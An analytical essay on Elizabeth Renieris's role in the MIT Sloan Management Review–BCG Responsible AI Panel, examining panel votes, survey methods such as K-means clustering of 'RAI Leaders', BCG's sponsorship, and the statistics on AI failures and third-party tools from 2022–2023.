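# Elizabeth Renieris and the MIT Sloan Management Review–BCG Responsible AI Panel

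## How the panel works and what Renieris does on it

The Responsible AI Panel is a group of experts that MIT Sloan Management Review (MIT SMR) and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) have polled each year since 2022 on how organizations govern their use of artificial intelligence. MIT SMR is the management magazine of MIT's business school, and BCG is a management consultancy. Elizabeth M. Renieris, a lawyer who writes on technology and human rights, joined at the start as guest editor. She has since co-written the program's two main reports and many of the articles that present the panel's answers.

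MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG define "responsible AI" (RAI) as a framework of principles, policies, tools and processes for developing and running AI systems so that they benefit people and society at large "while still achieving transformative business impact." On a strict reading, a company that shelves a profitable but harmful system meets only half of this definition, because of the last clause. An RAI program, as the project uses the term, is the set of policies, staff, reviews and tools that one organization sets up to put the framework into practice.

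The program draws its evidence from the panel and a global executive survey. In each round of the panel, the editors send out a one-sentence statement, which they call a provocation, and the panelists mark how far they agree and add a short comment. MIT SMR publishes all the answers below the resulting article. The panel had more than 25 members when Renieris, Kiron and Mills published the program's first main report, *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (2022), and it has since grown to more than 50. The team ran the survey, which goes to more than 1,000 managers, in 2022, 2023 and 2025. BCG (2022) reported that the first sample was 1,093 executives in 22 industries and 96 countries, all from organizations with revenues above $100 million a year. The 2023 sample had 1,240 respondents, including 77 from a separate survey in Africa and 201 from a localized version in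 China.

### Renieris's work outside the panel

Renieris studied at Harvard College and earned a law degree at Vanderbilt and a master of laws at the London School of Economics. Her first job after law school was in the general counsel's office of the US Department of Homeland Security. In 2012 she moved to London, where she worked on the first draft of what became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. She then worked at start-ups and as a blockchain lawyer, a label she says she got for having read the Bitcoin white paper. She attributed the bad conduct she saw in those years partly to who was involved, with technologists failing to communicate with lawyers and policy makers, and in late 2017 she founded a consultancy, Hackylawyer, to translate between them.

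In January 2021 the University of Notre Dame announced Renieris's appointment as founding director of the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab, which IBM funded with seed money. The lab was meant to produce toolkits, model laws and model audits, while the university's older ethics center produced journal articles. Renieris also became a senior research associate at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, where, according to the lab, she would work on the ethics of digital identity systems that use AI. By September 2022 her biography in the MIT SMR report listed her posts at Oxford and Hackylawyer and no longer mentioned Notre Dame. She is also the first expert-in-residence at the London AI Hub, according to SXSW London's more recent speaker page, *Elizabeth Renieris*.

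Renieris sets out her views most fully in her book *Beyond Data* (2023), which argues that lawmakers have spent fifty years protecting data when they should have been protecting people. Data protection laws date from the 1970s, when a known organization held a known database for a stated purpose, and a person who received notice could plausibly keep some control. Data now runs through sensors, networks and machine-learning systems that few companies can map even for themselves, so she calls individual control "pure fantasy". Companies have also reduced privacy to the technical matter of keeping data secret and secure. A firm can encrypt everything and still manipulate or discriminate against its users. If it may not use personal data for some purpose, it can generate synthetic data instead. She proposes starting from the thirty-odd rights in international human rights law, which people hold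 whatever the technology. She warns that the commercial interests that control data and technology will also end up controlling any governance built around data or a particular technology.

That last warning fits poorly with responsible AI programs, in which companies govern their own use of one particular technology. Reviewers of the book raised a different objection. In *New Technologies and the Return to Human Rights* (2023), Su thought the diagnosis largely successful and the history of privacy law worth retelling, but found the book "light on details" about how human rights would work in practice. She doubted that rights, which lawyers have mostly framed as limits on the state, could address who owns and controls technology companies. In *A Historiography of Amnesia* (2024), Dao went further, arguing that Renieris returns to a "nostalgic fantasy" of human rights as uncontested common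 ground and passes over a large critical literature that disputes this view. Su's objection about the lack of detail is more relevant to a program about company practice, since a manager who accepts all of *Beyond Data* still has to work out what to do differently.

She had already supplied some of that in 2021 on *Me, Myself, and AI*, a podcast that MIT SMR and BCG produce together. In *Starting Now On Technology Ethics*, she told the hosts that no company can discuss the ethics of a technology apart from its own values, and that with so much teaching material available, executives who ignore the subject are close to "reckless". Asked what would align incentives, she said that a company has no reason to audit its algorithms and publish the result, even if it might privately like to know, but that most would do so if a law required it. She also suggested looking at the expertise on company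 boards and at share structures that leave one or two founders in control. Education, she said, "is not a substitute for regulation", though companies should not wait for regulation before acting. She compared this to dietary advice, where governments issued guidelines based on imperfect knowledge, got some wrong and revised them. She thought AI called for the same willingness to act early and correct later.

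A year later, *Why Top Management Should Focus on Responsible AI* (April 2022), the first article drawn from the panel, introduced Renieris as guest editor of the responsible AI initiative. She wrote it with David Kiron and Steven Mills. She was still guest editor when the second report came out in June 2023; later articles call her a contributing editor. Kiron, her most regular co-author, is an editorial director at MIT SMR. Mills is a managing director and partner at BCG and its chief AI ethics officer. Anne Kleppe, also of BCG, joined the by-line later. Of the three people who wrote the 2022 report, only Renieris came from outside both the magazine and BCG. The shared by-lines don't show who wrote what, and her individual views on the program's subject appear mainly in press releases. In one from September 2022, she told companies to treat responsible AI as an expression of their "deeper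 corporate culture and values."

### One round, from statement to advice

Soon after the 2022 report, the editors asked the panel to respond to the provocation "Executives usually think of RAI as a technology issue." Of the 20 panelists who answered, eight (40%) agreed or strongly agreed, three (15%) disagreed or strongly disagreed, and nine (45%) did neither, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Executives Are Coming to See RAI as More Than Just a Technology Issue*.

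Twenty panelists answered, so each answer accounts for five percentage points. If one person had moved from the middle to "agree", the two larger groups would have changed places. The organizers chose the panelists for their expertise, not at random from a wider population, so there is no margin of error to calculate, and "40% of experts" means eight particular people. The panelists were also judging what other people think. Ten of the fourteen quoted in the article's main text worked for companies, among them H&M, eBay, IBM and Eli Lilly, and several ran AI or AI ethics there, so they were partly describing their own colleagues.

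The comments are more informative than the count, partly because they show why the middle group was so large. Many panelists did not want to generalize about executives at all. Linda Leopold, head of responsible AI and data at H&M Group, wrote that people see the subject through their own specialty, whether data science, human rights or sustainability. Belona Sonna, a doctoral candidate at the Australian National University, expected technically trained people to think of a robust model and those with a social background to think of a model that fits society's values. Aisha Naseer of Huawei thought the answer depended on how much a company uses AI.

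David Hardoon, chief data and AI officer at UnionBank of the Philippines, was among those who agreed. He said that most organizations approach RAI by installing platforms and software. Nitzan Mekel-Bobrov, eBay's chief AI officer, said that in his experience executives understand that AI raises legal and compliance problems but wrongly assume the remedy is purely technical. A panelist with that view could reasonably agree or disagree with the statement.

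A "disagree" vote is also hard to interpret. One panelist commented that executives tend to see RAI as "a distraction", know very little about it and care mostly about profit, and that it will stay on the periphery until regulation arrives. The panelist appears to be Tshilidzi Marwala of the University of Johannesburg, who disagreed with the provocation. If so, at least one of the three "disagree" votes came from someone who thought the situation was worse than the provocation claimed.

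The headline's claim that executives are "coming to see" RAI as more than a technology issue also rests on the comments. Francesca Rossi, who leads AI ethics at IBM, thought the statement had been true until a few years earlier. Simon Chesterman of AI Singapore expected RAI to follow corporate social responsibility and privacy from a side concern to a bottom-line one, and Vipin Gopal of Eli Lilly thought companies new to AI had yet to make the shift. These are informed impressions, but the provocation did not ask about change and the panel voted only once. Among those who took a side, agreement outnumbered disagreement eight to three, so a reader who saw only the votes would have expected a gloomier headline.

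At this point the writers brought in the executive survey. Technical leaders, such as a chief information or technology officer, ran the RAI initiative at 31% of organizations. The article offers this as "a similar story" to Hardoon's remark about the dominance of technical approaches, but it fits at least as well with the opposite view, since at more than two-thirds of organizations no technical leader was in charge. And who runs an initiative is weak evidence of how executives think about it. (The chart rests on 1,202 answers, not the 1,093 behind the main report, apparently because the team swapped the main survey's respondents in Africa and China for those from separate surveys there.)

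RAI Leaders, the most mature organizations in the survey, involved an average of 4.6 roles in their RAI efforts, compared with 2.9 at all the others, or Non-Leaders. An RAI committee or board existed at 28% of Leaders and 10% of Non-Leaders.

Out of this came three recommendations for organizations that want their top executives to take a wider view:

- Bring diverse voices together. This follows from the comments about specialists seeing only their own part, and the figures on roles and committees support it.
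- Embrace nontechnical solutions, such as policies and structural changes. The basis here is the complaint by Mekel-Bobrov and others that executives expect technology to fix the problem.
- Focus on culture. The writers quote Mekel-Bobrov again, and Paula Goldman of Salesforce had made the same point.

The writers say they also drew on their own experience of RAI work. A different vote would probably not have changed the advice, since the same three recommendations could have stood if eight panelists had disagreed and three agreed. The panel contributed arguments and examples. None of the recommendations concerns regulation, although one panelist had called it the condition for any progress and Renieris had argued for compulsory audits on the podcast a year earlier. This may be simply because the article is addressed to managers, who cannot pass laws.

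### How an organization becomes an RAI Leader

The program repeatedly compares Leaders with Non-Leaders. The team separates the two groups using a multistep procedure rather than a checklist with a pass mark. The fullest account, in the methods note to the 2023 survey, gives these steps.

1. The team takes each respondent's answers to three questions. What does your organization consider part of its RAI program? To what extent has it implemented those policies and processes across the organization? And which considerations do you personally regard as part of responsible AI? For the question about the program's contents and the one about personal views, respondents can tick as many options as they like.
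2. It turns the answers into numbers. It first sorts the options in each of the two tick-box questions into six categories, so that the organization's practice and the respondent's own outlook carry equal weight.
3. It runs K-means clustering, a standard algorithm for sorting data into groups. Each respondent is a point whose coordinates are the coded answers. The algorithm places K provisional centers among the points, assigns every point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats until the groups settle. The aim is to make the squared distances between points and their centers add up to as little as possible.
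4. It checks the choice of K, which the analyst has to supply, by exploring the data and by plotting it with UMAP, a technique that flattens many dimensions into a picture while trying to keep neighboring points together. The team settled on three groups.
5. It compares the groups on scale, meaning how widely the organization has deployed its RAI efforts, and on scope, meaning how many elements and topics they take in. The group that comes out highest on both gets the name RAI Leaders.

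Renieris and colleagues described the 2022 method more briefly, but with the same algorithm, three groups and ideas of scale and scope.

The notes for both years describe the clusters as "naturally occurring", which is a little strong. K-means returns three groups whenever an analyst asks for three, even if the companies range smoothly from careless to thorough. The plots are a sensible check, but interpreting them takes judgment. The boundary also depends on that year's sample, so a Leader is an organization that reported more than others did that year, rather than one that met a fixed standard.

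The question about personal views has a less obvious problem. The team's definition of scope includes the topics that the RAI program covers, such as fairness, safety and environmental impact, but the question asks what the respondent "personally" regards as part of responsible AI. A manager with broad views can therefore raise a company with a narrow program toward the top group, and a colleague with narrower views could lower the same company's placement.

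More fundamentally, all three questions are about what managers say their organizations do, or what they themselves believe. None covers whether the company's systems treated anyone unfairly, whether a review ever stopped a launch, or whether an outsider had checked. These data therefore can't distinguish a company whose policies work from one that only has extensive written policies and a confident respondent. In a survey by BCG's technical unit GAMMA, 55% of respondents overestimated the maturity of their RAI programs, as BizTechReports noted. Answers to the three questions about concrete elements are probably less inflated than a manager's overall self-rating would be, but managers have the same reasons to be generous in both.

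This also limits what the comparisons can show. Governance is one of the elements that count toward scope, so Leaders more often have an RAI committee partly because of how the team picked them. The gap in roles, 4.6 against 2.9, is more informative because roles are not among the clustering questions. But respondents who tick many boxes on one question tend to tick many on the next, so I would put some weight on the direction of that gap and very little on its size.

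### BCG's part in the research

BCG pays for this work, helps to write it and sells advice on its subject. The Middle East edition of MIT SMR published a version of the 2022 report under the by-line of Sumair Sayed (2022), with a notice that the research and analysis took place "under the direction of the authors" as part of an MIT SMR initiative "in collaboration with and sponsored by Boston Consulting Group." The notice gives real assurance about who was in charge, but BCG was still closely involved, because one of the three authors was Mills. His work at BCG includes guiding clients as they design and implement RAI programs, according to the biographies that Renieris and colleagues printed with the report.

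BCG's involvement went beyond one author. In *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, Mills, Singer and colleagues presented the study's findings to BCG's business readers, telling them that RAI can bring a company tangible benefits. All five of Mills's co-authors on that piece are also listed as contributors to the report.

MIT SMR treats such partnerships as a normal part of its research. The responsible AI program is part of its Big Ideas initiatives, in which the magazine's editors work with consulting firms, foundations and other institutions on surveys, interviews and reports. On its page for prospective partners, the magazine promises that a partner will build its "perception as a trusted source" and directs interested companies to the sales team. In the responsible AI program, the editors and the sponsor write together. MIT Sloan Management Review's *MIT SMR Connections*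 describes a different arrangement, in which a unit now closed to new work produced sponsor-funded content "separately from the editorial group."

The sponsor's name is on the reports, and many panelists work for companies with AI businesses and reputations to protect. These interests are more likely to influence what the team asks and which findings it puts first, and they don't in themselves make the percentages wrong. In 2022, the main findings were that most companies fall short on RAI and that the few Leaders see business benefits from it. Those findings may well be true, but they also suit a firm that sells RAI advice. Both rely on managers' own reports, so an outside check, such as an independent audit of a few dozen Leaders and Non-Leaders, would be more useful than another round of the same survey.

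## 2022: responsible AI as part of being a responsible company

### The panel's questions

In 2022 the editors mainly asked the panel where responsible AI belongs in a company and what it does for the business. They began in April with the provocation "Responsible AI should be a part of the top management agenda." Of 21 panelists, 18 (86%) agreed or strongly agreed, and three neither agreed nor disagreed. Kiron and colleagues defined a top management agenda as a short list of named strategic priorities or a regular item at leadership meetings. Panelists could so agree without endorsing any particular spending or rule, which may be partly why nobody disagreed.

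Steven Vosloo, a digital policy specialist at UNICEF, gave the most practical reason for executives to be involved. He argued that product managers and developers are under constant pressure to meet corporate targets, so they need top management to tell them its priorities and support them. Jaya Kolhatkar of Hulu and Slawek Kierner of the health insurer Humana focused more on people outside the company, such as viewers whose opinions a streaming service can shape and patients who won't use a medical tool unless they trust it. Most of the doubts were about the executives. Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon, wanted evidence that their attention does any good, and cited Google's firing of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru. Brian Yutko of Boeing said that some applications need much more senior oversight than others.

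Managers in the executive survey largely agreed with the panel. In the April article, 82% wanted RAI on their company's top agenda, but far fewer said it was there ("only half" in the text, 55% in the chart). Stackpole's *New report documents the business benefits of 'responsible AI'* gives the final report's figures as 84% and 56%. The gap was therefore 27 points in April, using the chart's figure, and 28 in the final report. Some gap was likely, because it is easier for a manager to say RAI should be a top priority than for a company to make it one.

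The panel's next provocation was "Organizations should tie their responsible AI efforts to their corporate social responsibility efforts." Corporate social responsibility (CSR) covers a company's work on social and environmental matters beyond its ordinary business. Eleven of 21 panelists agreed, five disagreed and five did neither, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Should Organizations Link Responsible AI and Corporate Social Responsibility?* Nitzan Mekel-Bobrov of eBay thought the link was natural, since preventing bias and being transparent are already CSR principles. Craig Martell of Lyft disagreed. He saw CSR as a set of efforts aimed at particular causes, and wanted responsible AI to be required for every model, just as a safe workplace is a matter of course.

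Other objections were about how CSR tends to work in practice. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore recalled the old worry that it moves accountability from the legal or compliance department to marketing. Vosloo expected companies to change their CSR priorities over time. Kim cited Enron, which gave to good causes while deceiving people. Ashley Casovan of the Responsible AI Institute is counted among those who agreed, but she wrote, "I don't think that responsible AI should be tied to CSR." Her reason was that many companies keep CSR out of their main decisions. If the editors had gone by her comment, the count would have been ten to six.

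In the survey, 90% of managers said their RAI and CSR efforts were connected, including 18% who said "to a minor extent"; only 47% chose "moderate" or "great". As MIT Sloan Management Review noted, the panelists were judging what companies should do and the managers were describing what theirs did, so the two results don't conflict. Among RAI Leaders, 73% reported a link, compared with 35% of Non-Leaders. The article labels these answers "strongly agree/agree", which suggests they come from a separate question.

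Nineteen of 22 panelists disagreed that "RAI constrains AI-related innovation". Many narrowed what counts as innovation, as the title of MIT Sloan Management Review's *RAI Enables the Kind of Innovation That Matters* suggests. Tshilidzi Marwala of the University of Johannesburg said that ethics and regulation address harmful innovation without hampering innovation as a whole. If only beneficial innovation counts, blocking harmful products doesn't constrain innovation, so the vote is weak evidence about whether RAI slows companies down. David Hardoon of UnionBank of the Philippines addressed that question more directly, saying that RAI constrains the mathematical side of AI "to some extent" and that, where companies apply AI, "it must". He compared it to traffic rules, which limit how fast people drive.

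Some panelists did make testable claims. Linda Leopold of H&M Group said that ethically designed systems are more reliable and give a company a competitive advantage. Philip Dawson, then at the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, said that RAI gets products to market faster, and pointed to the growing number of firms selling RAI software. Companies' willingness to pay for RAI tools doesn't show that the tools get products to market faster.

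In another round that year, 17 of 20 panelists agreed with the provocation "Mature RAI programs minimize AI system failures". In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures*, Kim argued that a system that fails ethically has simply failed, which makes the claim close to true by definition. Casovan said that without a shared standard for RAI "it depends". Vosloo thought programs could reduce failures but not minimize them, because a responsibly built system can still have a badly chosen goal or connect poorly with other systems. Richard Benjamins of Telefónica agreed with the provocation but saw no guarantee that a company would act to prevent a likely failure it had spotted, "especially when the 'failure' is beneficial for the business model."

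### The September report

Renieris, Kiron and Mills drew on the survey and the early panel rounds for their September 2022 report, *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible*. Of the survey's 1,093 respondents, 52% said their organization had an RAI program, and 79% of those called it limited in scale and scope.

Renieris and colleagues wrote that nearly a quarter of respondents had experienced an AI failure, anything from a technical lapse to an outcome that put people at risk. The article on the failures round gives a figure of 70% for what appears to be the same survey. A looser definition can't easily explain the difference, since the lower figure already includes minor lapses. The 70% may be a share of a smaller group, such as companies that use AI heavily, but the article presents it as a share of respondents. Mills and colleagues thought the lower figure understated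 the problem, because companies without a responsible AI program may not know when their systems have failed.

The obstacles managers named most often were a shortage of people with RAI expertise (54%) and staff with too little training or knowledge (53%). They also cited too little attention from senior leaders and too little funding (43% each), low awareness of RAI initiatives (42%), and confusion over the term itself (36%), Stackpole reported.

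Leaders were more committed to responsible AI than Non-Leaders on every measure in BCG's press release for the report. It was on the top agenda at 74% of Leaders and 46% of Non-Leaders, and 77% of Leaders were putting material resources into it, compared with 39% of Non-Leaders. Among Leaders, 61% rejected the idea that responsible AI was a "check the box" exercise, compared with 44% of Non-Leaders.

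From these differences, the writers argued that RAI follows from a company's values and from duties to a wide range of people, including society as a whole. Monitaur (2022), in a summary of the report, quoted its resulting advice to "focus on being a responsible company." Renieris told companies in the press release to take "a more expansive view of their stakeholders". This is close to the argument of her book, which puts duties to people before rules for a particular technology. But Mills said much the same in the same release, describing RAI at the leading companies as an extension of their culture and "less about focusing on a particular technology".

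### Do values explain the Leaders?

The survey shows that companies with broad RAI programs also tend to report a link with CSR. But a large, profitable, well-managed company can afford both an ethics team and a sustainability department, and may have them without one leading to the other. The obstacles managers reported fit this explanation fairly well, since they complained most about missing skills and training, which money can buy, and less often about leaders who didn't care. Local laws, wealth and labor markets could also contribute. An earlier survey (BCG, 2021) found that a company's region predicted its RAI maturity better than its industry did, with Europe and North America ahead. A fair test would be whether companies with stronger values still had better programs than others of similar size and profitability in the same country and industry.

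The team's method of identifying Leaders also favors the thesis. The clustering counts respondents' personal views, so someone who thinks of responsible AI in terms of society and the environment is more likely to be classed as a Leader. Leaders would therefore be expected to take a broader view of their duties.

The measure of values is also weak. A connection to CSR is evidence that a company has a CSR program, but several panelists had warned in May that companies with such programs can still behave badly, so a company like Enron could also have answered yes.

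I think Benjamins's comment about profitable failures is a better argument for the thesis than anything in the survey. A company can hire experts, write policies and test its models, and still launch a system that harms people because the system makes money. A checklist won't prevent that if senior managers are willing to overrule it. But this shows only that a program needs someone with the will and the power to stop a launch. The company's values could provide that, but so could a regulator or the threat of a lawsuit.

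The benefits that Leaders reported have similar problems. Half of Leaders said RAI had given them better products and services, compared with 19% of Non-Leaders. The shares were 48% and 14% for a more distinctive brand, and 43% and 17% for faster innovation. These managers were judging the effects of their own program, which they had often helped to fund or run, and they could not know how their products would have turned out without it. The cause could also run the other way, since a company whose AI products sell well has more money to spend on governing them.

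Earlier in the year, the innovation article gave higher figures for Leaders, with 70% reporting better products and 64% reporting faster innovation. Its chart used only 619 respondents, about half the usual number. Across all respondents, the two sets of figures agree fairly well. Nearly 40% of the 619 reported faster innovation, which is about a fifth of the full sample, and the later percentages for Leaders and Non-Leaders also average about a fifth. The higher figures probably leave out people who did not answer the question about benefits, so the lower figures are safer to quote.

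A survey from Ohio State University's Moritz College of Law also found that companies with more developed programs reported more value from them. Every respondent reported at least some value. Some of the programs must have been disappointing, so there is reason to doubt the answers, or at least to question whether the respondents were representative.

The most specific claim, from Mills and colleagues, was that companies that put scaling RAI ahead of scaling AI have nearly 30% fewer failures. But Mills told CIO Dive that companies with mature AI and a leading RAI program had 30% fewer failures than companies with mature AI alone. The second version fits the data better because the team surveyed companies only once, in spring 2022. It could see which companies had both mature AI and a leading RAI program, but had little basis for saying which they had built first. The team counted a company's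 AI as "mature" if a manager chose one of the top two of four adoption levels, so companies with very different numbers of AI systems were grouped together.

Companies that monitor their systems closely should find more failures, so a lower count among Leaders is stronger evidence for the claim than it looks. But managers of well-regarded programs have more reason to keep failures quiet, and the survey can't show which effect is larger.

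Regional answers are another reason for caution. In Africa, 69% of respondents said their organizations were ready for new AI rules, according to BCG, as did 63% in China but only 51% of Leaders worldwide. Yet 55% of the African respondents said their RAI efforts were at most a year old. The regional samples were small, with 100 people in Africa and 99 in China according to EMARKETER's *Factors Hampering Responsible AI Initiatives at Their Company According to Executives Worldwide* (2022), and managers in different countries may have had different laws in mind. Even so, managers' confidence is evidently a poor guide to how developed their programs are.

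### How many companies had a mature program?

Accounts of the 2022 survey give several answers, which measure different things:

| Share of respondents | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 52% | Those who said their organization had an RAI program |
| 25% | Those with a "comprehensive" or "fully mature" program, as usually reported |
| 16% | RAI Leaders, the top group from the clustering |
| About 11% | Those with a program they did not call limited in scale and scope |

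The last figure is a calculation. If 79% of the companies with a program called it limited, 21% did not, and 0.52 × 0.21 is 0.109.

Leaders only had to report more than other companies did, so the share of Leaders can be higher than the 11% of respondents that had a program without such limits. If 16% of respondents were Leaders, about a third or more of them did not have such a program. Mills and colleagues therefore went too far in calling the whole group "fully mature".

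The 25% figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others. A quarter of all respondents would be 48% of those with a program, but only 21% of those with a program said it wasn't limited. More than a quarter of them would therefore have had a program that was both "fully mature" and limited. Also, of the 42% of respondents who said AI was a top strategic priority, 19% had a fully implemented RAI program, which is 8% of the whole sample. For the total to reach 25%, 29% of the other companies would need one, so companies that gave AI lower priority would have been more likely to have a fully implemented program.

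The press release and Stackpole both treat the 25% as a share of all respondents, but VentureBeat described it as a share of the 56% who said that RAI was already a top priority. On VentureBeat's reading, the 25% would be 14% of the sample, which is consistent with the other figures. VentureBeat is not a strong authority here, because it seems to have taken the 42% to be about responsible AI when it was about AI in general. If the 25% is a share of all respondents, many managers probably overrated their programs, since BCG found in the 2021 survey that almost half of the companies that believed they had a mature program were lagging behind. The arithmetic makes the smaller base more likely but doesn't prove it.

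The choice of 2022 figure affects how much progress companies appear to have made. In 2026, BCG wrote that the share of companies with fully mature programs had risen from 16% in 2022 to 25% in 2025. But its own press release had given 25% for 2022, which would mean the share had not risen.

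## 2023 and 2024: bought-in tools, generative AI and new laws

In 2023 the editors turned from why companies should practice responsible AI (RAI) to whether RAI programs could cope with AI that companies had not built themselves. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT a few months earlier, and employees were already using it at work. *Building Robust RAI Programs as Third-Party AI Tools Proliferate* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2023) cited three Samsung employees who had leaked meeting notes and source code by typing them into ChatGPT. The writers worried about two overlapping problems: third-party AI, tools that an organization buys, licenses or accesses from outside, and shadow AI, which employees use without their managers' knowledge.

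### The panel's votes in 2023

The year's first provocation was "RAI programs effectively address the risks of third-party AI tools." Half of the 18 panelists agreed or strongly agreed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Responsible AI at Risk*. The editors had expected the question to be straightforward, but some panelists described what programs do and others described what programs should do.

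Riyanka Roy Choudhury, a fellow at Stanford's CodeX center, wrote that reducing third-party risk is one of the main aims of RAI programs, which leaves open whether they achieve it. Philip Dawson of Armilla AI agreed with the provocation but wrote that many companies "simply do not conduct tailored assessments" of the AI they buy. A panelist who disagreed wrote that programs should cover bought tools but tend to concentrate on in-house ones. Dawson and this panelist described much the same gap despite voting differently, so the nine "agree" votes are not all judgments that programs work.

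Panelists also disagreed about how to examine outside tools. Radhika Alla of the Mayo Clinic wanted companies to examine them as rigorously as their own, while Linda Leopold of H&M Group thought they needed different methods. A company could apply the same rigor with different methods, since a buyer often can't inspect a vendor's training data and has to get assurance some other way. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University pointed out that nobody could yet certify a bought tool as responsible, because the minimum standards did not exist. The editors advised companies to keep an inventory of all their AI, to extend their RAI programs to purchasing and to what happens after purchase, and to update them regularly.

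In the next round, 12 of the 19 panelists (63%) agreed that "Most RAI programs are unprepared to address the risks of new generative AI tools." Leopold voted "neither agree nor disagree", but MIT Sloan Management Review's *Are Responsible AI Programs Ready for Generative AI?* quotes her as believing that most programs were unprepared, so 13 would be a fairer count. This provocation was plainly about programs as they were at the time. That may be partly why the panel sounded gloomier than in the first round, although generative AI was itself a third-party tool for most companies.

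Richard Benjamins of Telefónica gave the most useful reason for the pessimism. Some programs evaluate an algorithm without a particular use in mind, and he thought this wouldn't work for a general-purpose tool, whose effects depend on what people do with it. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore argued that a program unable to adapt to new technology "wasn't fit for purpose to begin with". Several others said that principles such as transparency still applied. They probably do, but a reviewer can't learn from a principle how to test a chatbot that employees can use for almost anything. The editors recommended stronger foundations, more staff training and closer tracking of vendors, and warned companies not to assume they could "outsource liability".

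The editors then asked whether "the management of RAI should be centralized in a specific function" instead of being spread across business units. Only 12 panelists answered, although MIT Sloan Management Review gave the panel's size that year as 22. Half of the 12 agreed, but according to the magazine's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, 11 described an arrangement that was both centralized and decentralized. David Hardoon of Aboitiz Data Innovation strongly agreed, and wanted a central team to govern while each function put the rules into practice. Paula Goldman of Salesforce voted "neither" but seemed to want a similar structure, with engineering, legal and other teams handling their own areas under central oversight.

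Even the figure of 11 may overstate how many panelists wanted a mixture. The article's chart shows only that 92% of panelists "mentioned" centralized management, and Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership mentioned it to reject it. She thought central control became a handicap on complex projects and left out people who should be involved. If the editors counted her among the 11, at most ten panelists wanted a mixture.

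They recommended setting up a central team with clear decision rights that includes both strategic leaders and technical experts, and letting front-line managers report what isn't working. They also pointed out that a central team responsible for every use of AI may become a bottleneck, but one responsible only for recognized AI projects will miss undeclared uses, or shadow AI.

The last provocation of 2023 was that, as businesses learned more about AI's risks, "companies are making adequate investments in RAI." MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is Your Organization Investing Enough in Responsible AI?* describes 11 of the 13 panelists as "reluctant to agree". That group includes both those who disagreed and those who took no side, such as Dawson and Triveni Gandhi of Dataiku. The article's answer is "Probably Not" in the headline and "unclear" in the chart.

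Both answers have some support in the comments. Chesterman said that technology companies had cut safety teams in the "gold rush" around generative AI. Marwala said, without giving a source, that 20% of risk-aware companies invest in RAI programs. Hardoon asked how anyone could call spending adequate when companies had not agreed on what was sufficient. In the executive survey, fewer than half of managers thought their company was prepared to invest adequately. The editors advised leaders to learn more about AI risks, treat RAI as a continuing expense and agree on ways of measuring it.

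### Do bought tools fail more often?

The June 2023 report drew on that year's executive survey of 1,240 respondents from 59 industries and 87 countries. In BCG's press release, Renieris said that technology and regulation had changed dramatically within a year, "and yet, many of the fundamentals remain the same." She concluded that organizations urgently needed to invest in their responsible AI programs and scale them up. This continues the 2022 argument that responsible AI depends on being a responsible company. It is also compatible with the panel's doubts about generative AI, if by "fundamentals" she meant principles rather than companies' existing programs.

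The program's 2023 article with the fullest note on the survey's methods lists only Kiron and Mills as authors, so it is safer to credit the year's four panel articles to the magazine than to Renieris.

The report's best-known finding was that 55% of AI failures came from third-party tools. A reader could easily conclude that bought tools are more dangerous than tools a company builds, but 53% of the organizations used nothing else. In total, 78% used third-party AI, as Brown reported in *Third-party AI tools pose increasing risks for organizations*. (BCG's release called the same 78% "highly reliant" on it, which is a stronger claim.)

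If 78% of organizations used bought tools and 53% used only bought tools, then 25% used both kinds and 22% used no bought tools. As a rough check, suppose every organization had the same number of failures, and those using both kinds had half their failures from each. Bought tools would then account for about 66% of all failures (53 + 12.5), even if they were no more likely to fail than other tools. The reported figure is lower, at 55%.

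Companies that build AI probably use more of it, which gives them more chances to fail, so the published percentages don't show that bought tools are safer. A fair comparison would need the number of failures per tool or per use for both bought and in-house tools, which the percentages don't provide.

The meaning of "came from" is also somewhat unclear. BCG's release said that the failures "stem from" third-party tools, while BCG (2023), a summary for its own readers, said that the tools "are implicated in" them. The second wording would include failures that happened because a company fed bad data to a sound model or used it for the wrong purpose. Nitzan Mekel-Bobrov of eBay told the editors in the first round of 2023 that it was often difficult to separate the internal parts of a system from the external ones. Managers filling in a questionnaire must have had the same difficulty.

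The advice to review bought tools as well as in-house systems still holds. If bought tools play a part in roughly half of failures, a program that reviews only in-house systems will miss many of those failures, whichever kind fails more often. A fifth of the organizations using third-party AI did not evaluate its risks.

### More failures found, or fewer failures

The report also found that 51% of organizations that used seven methods to evaluate third-party tools had uncovered failures, compared with 24% of those that used three. The methods included contract terms, vendor audits and internal product reviews. BCG took the higher figure as a sign that checking works. It added that 68% of companies ran three or fewer checks, "so the true failure rate is likely much worse."

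BCG treated a lower figure as the success for regulated companies. Organizations whose AI use came under existing regulations not specific to AI, including many in finance and health care, were less likely than others to report failures (32% against 38%). The press release said they "report detecting fewer AI failures". BCG's summary dropped "detecting" and credited heavily regulated industries with "fewer AI failures".

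Both interpretations could be right, but the percentages alone can't establish either. The share of companies that report a failure depends on how many had one and on how many of those noticed it and were willing to say so. If half of the unregulated companies that had a failure reported it, the reported 38% would mean that 76% had one. The true rate for regulated companies would be much lower, about 46%, if 70% of those with a failure reported it, but slightly higher, at 80%, if only 40% did.

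Regulated organizations also reported more mature RAI programs, so the same uncertainty applies as with the Leaders' failures in 2022, because they may look harder for failures or be less willing to disclose them. Comparing regulated and unregulated companies that ran the same number of checks would help, but it wouldn't account for any difference in how openly they report failures.

The result for the seven methods has other possible explanations too. A company may add checks because something has already gone wrong, or run more of them because it uses more AI. Still, more checking very probably does find more failures. Later in 2023, MIT Sloan Management Review warned in the investment article that companies spending little on RAI "might not find issues simply because they aren't looking for them." The same caution applies to the regulated companies.

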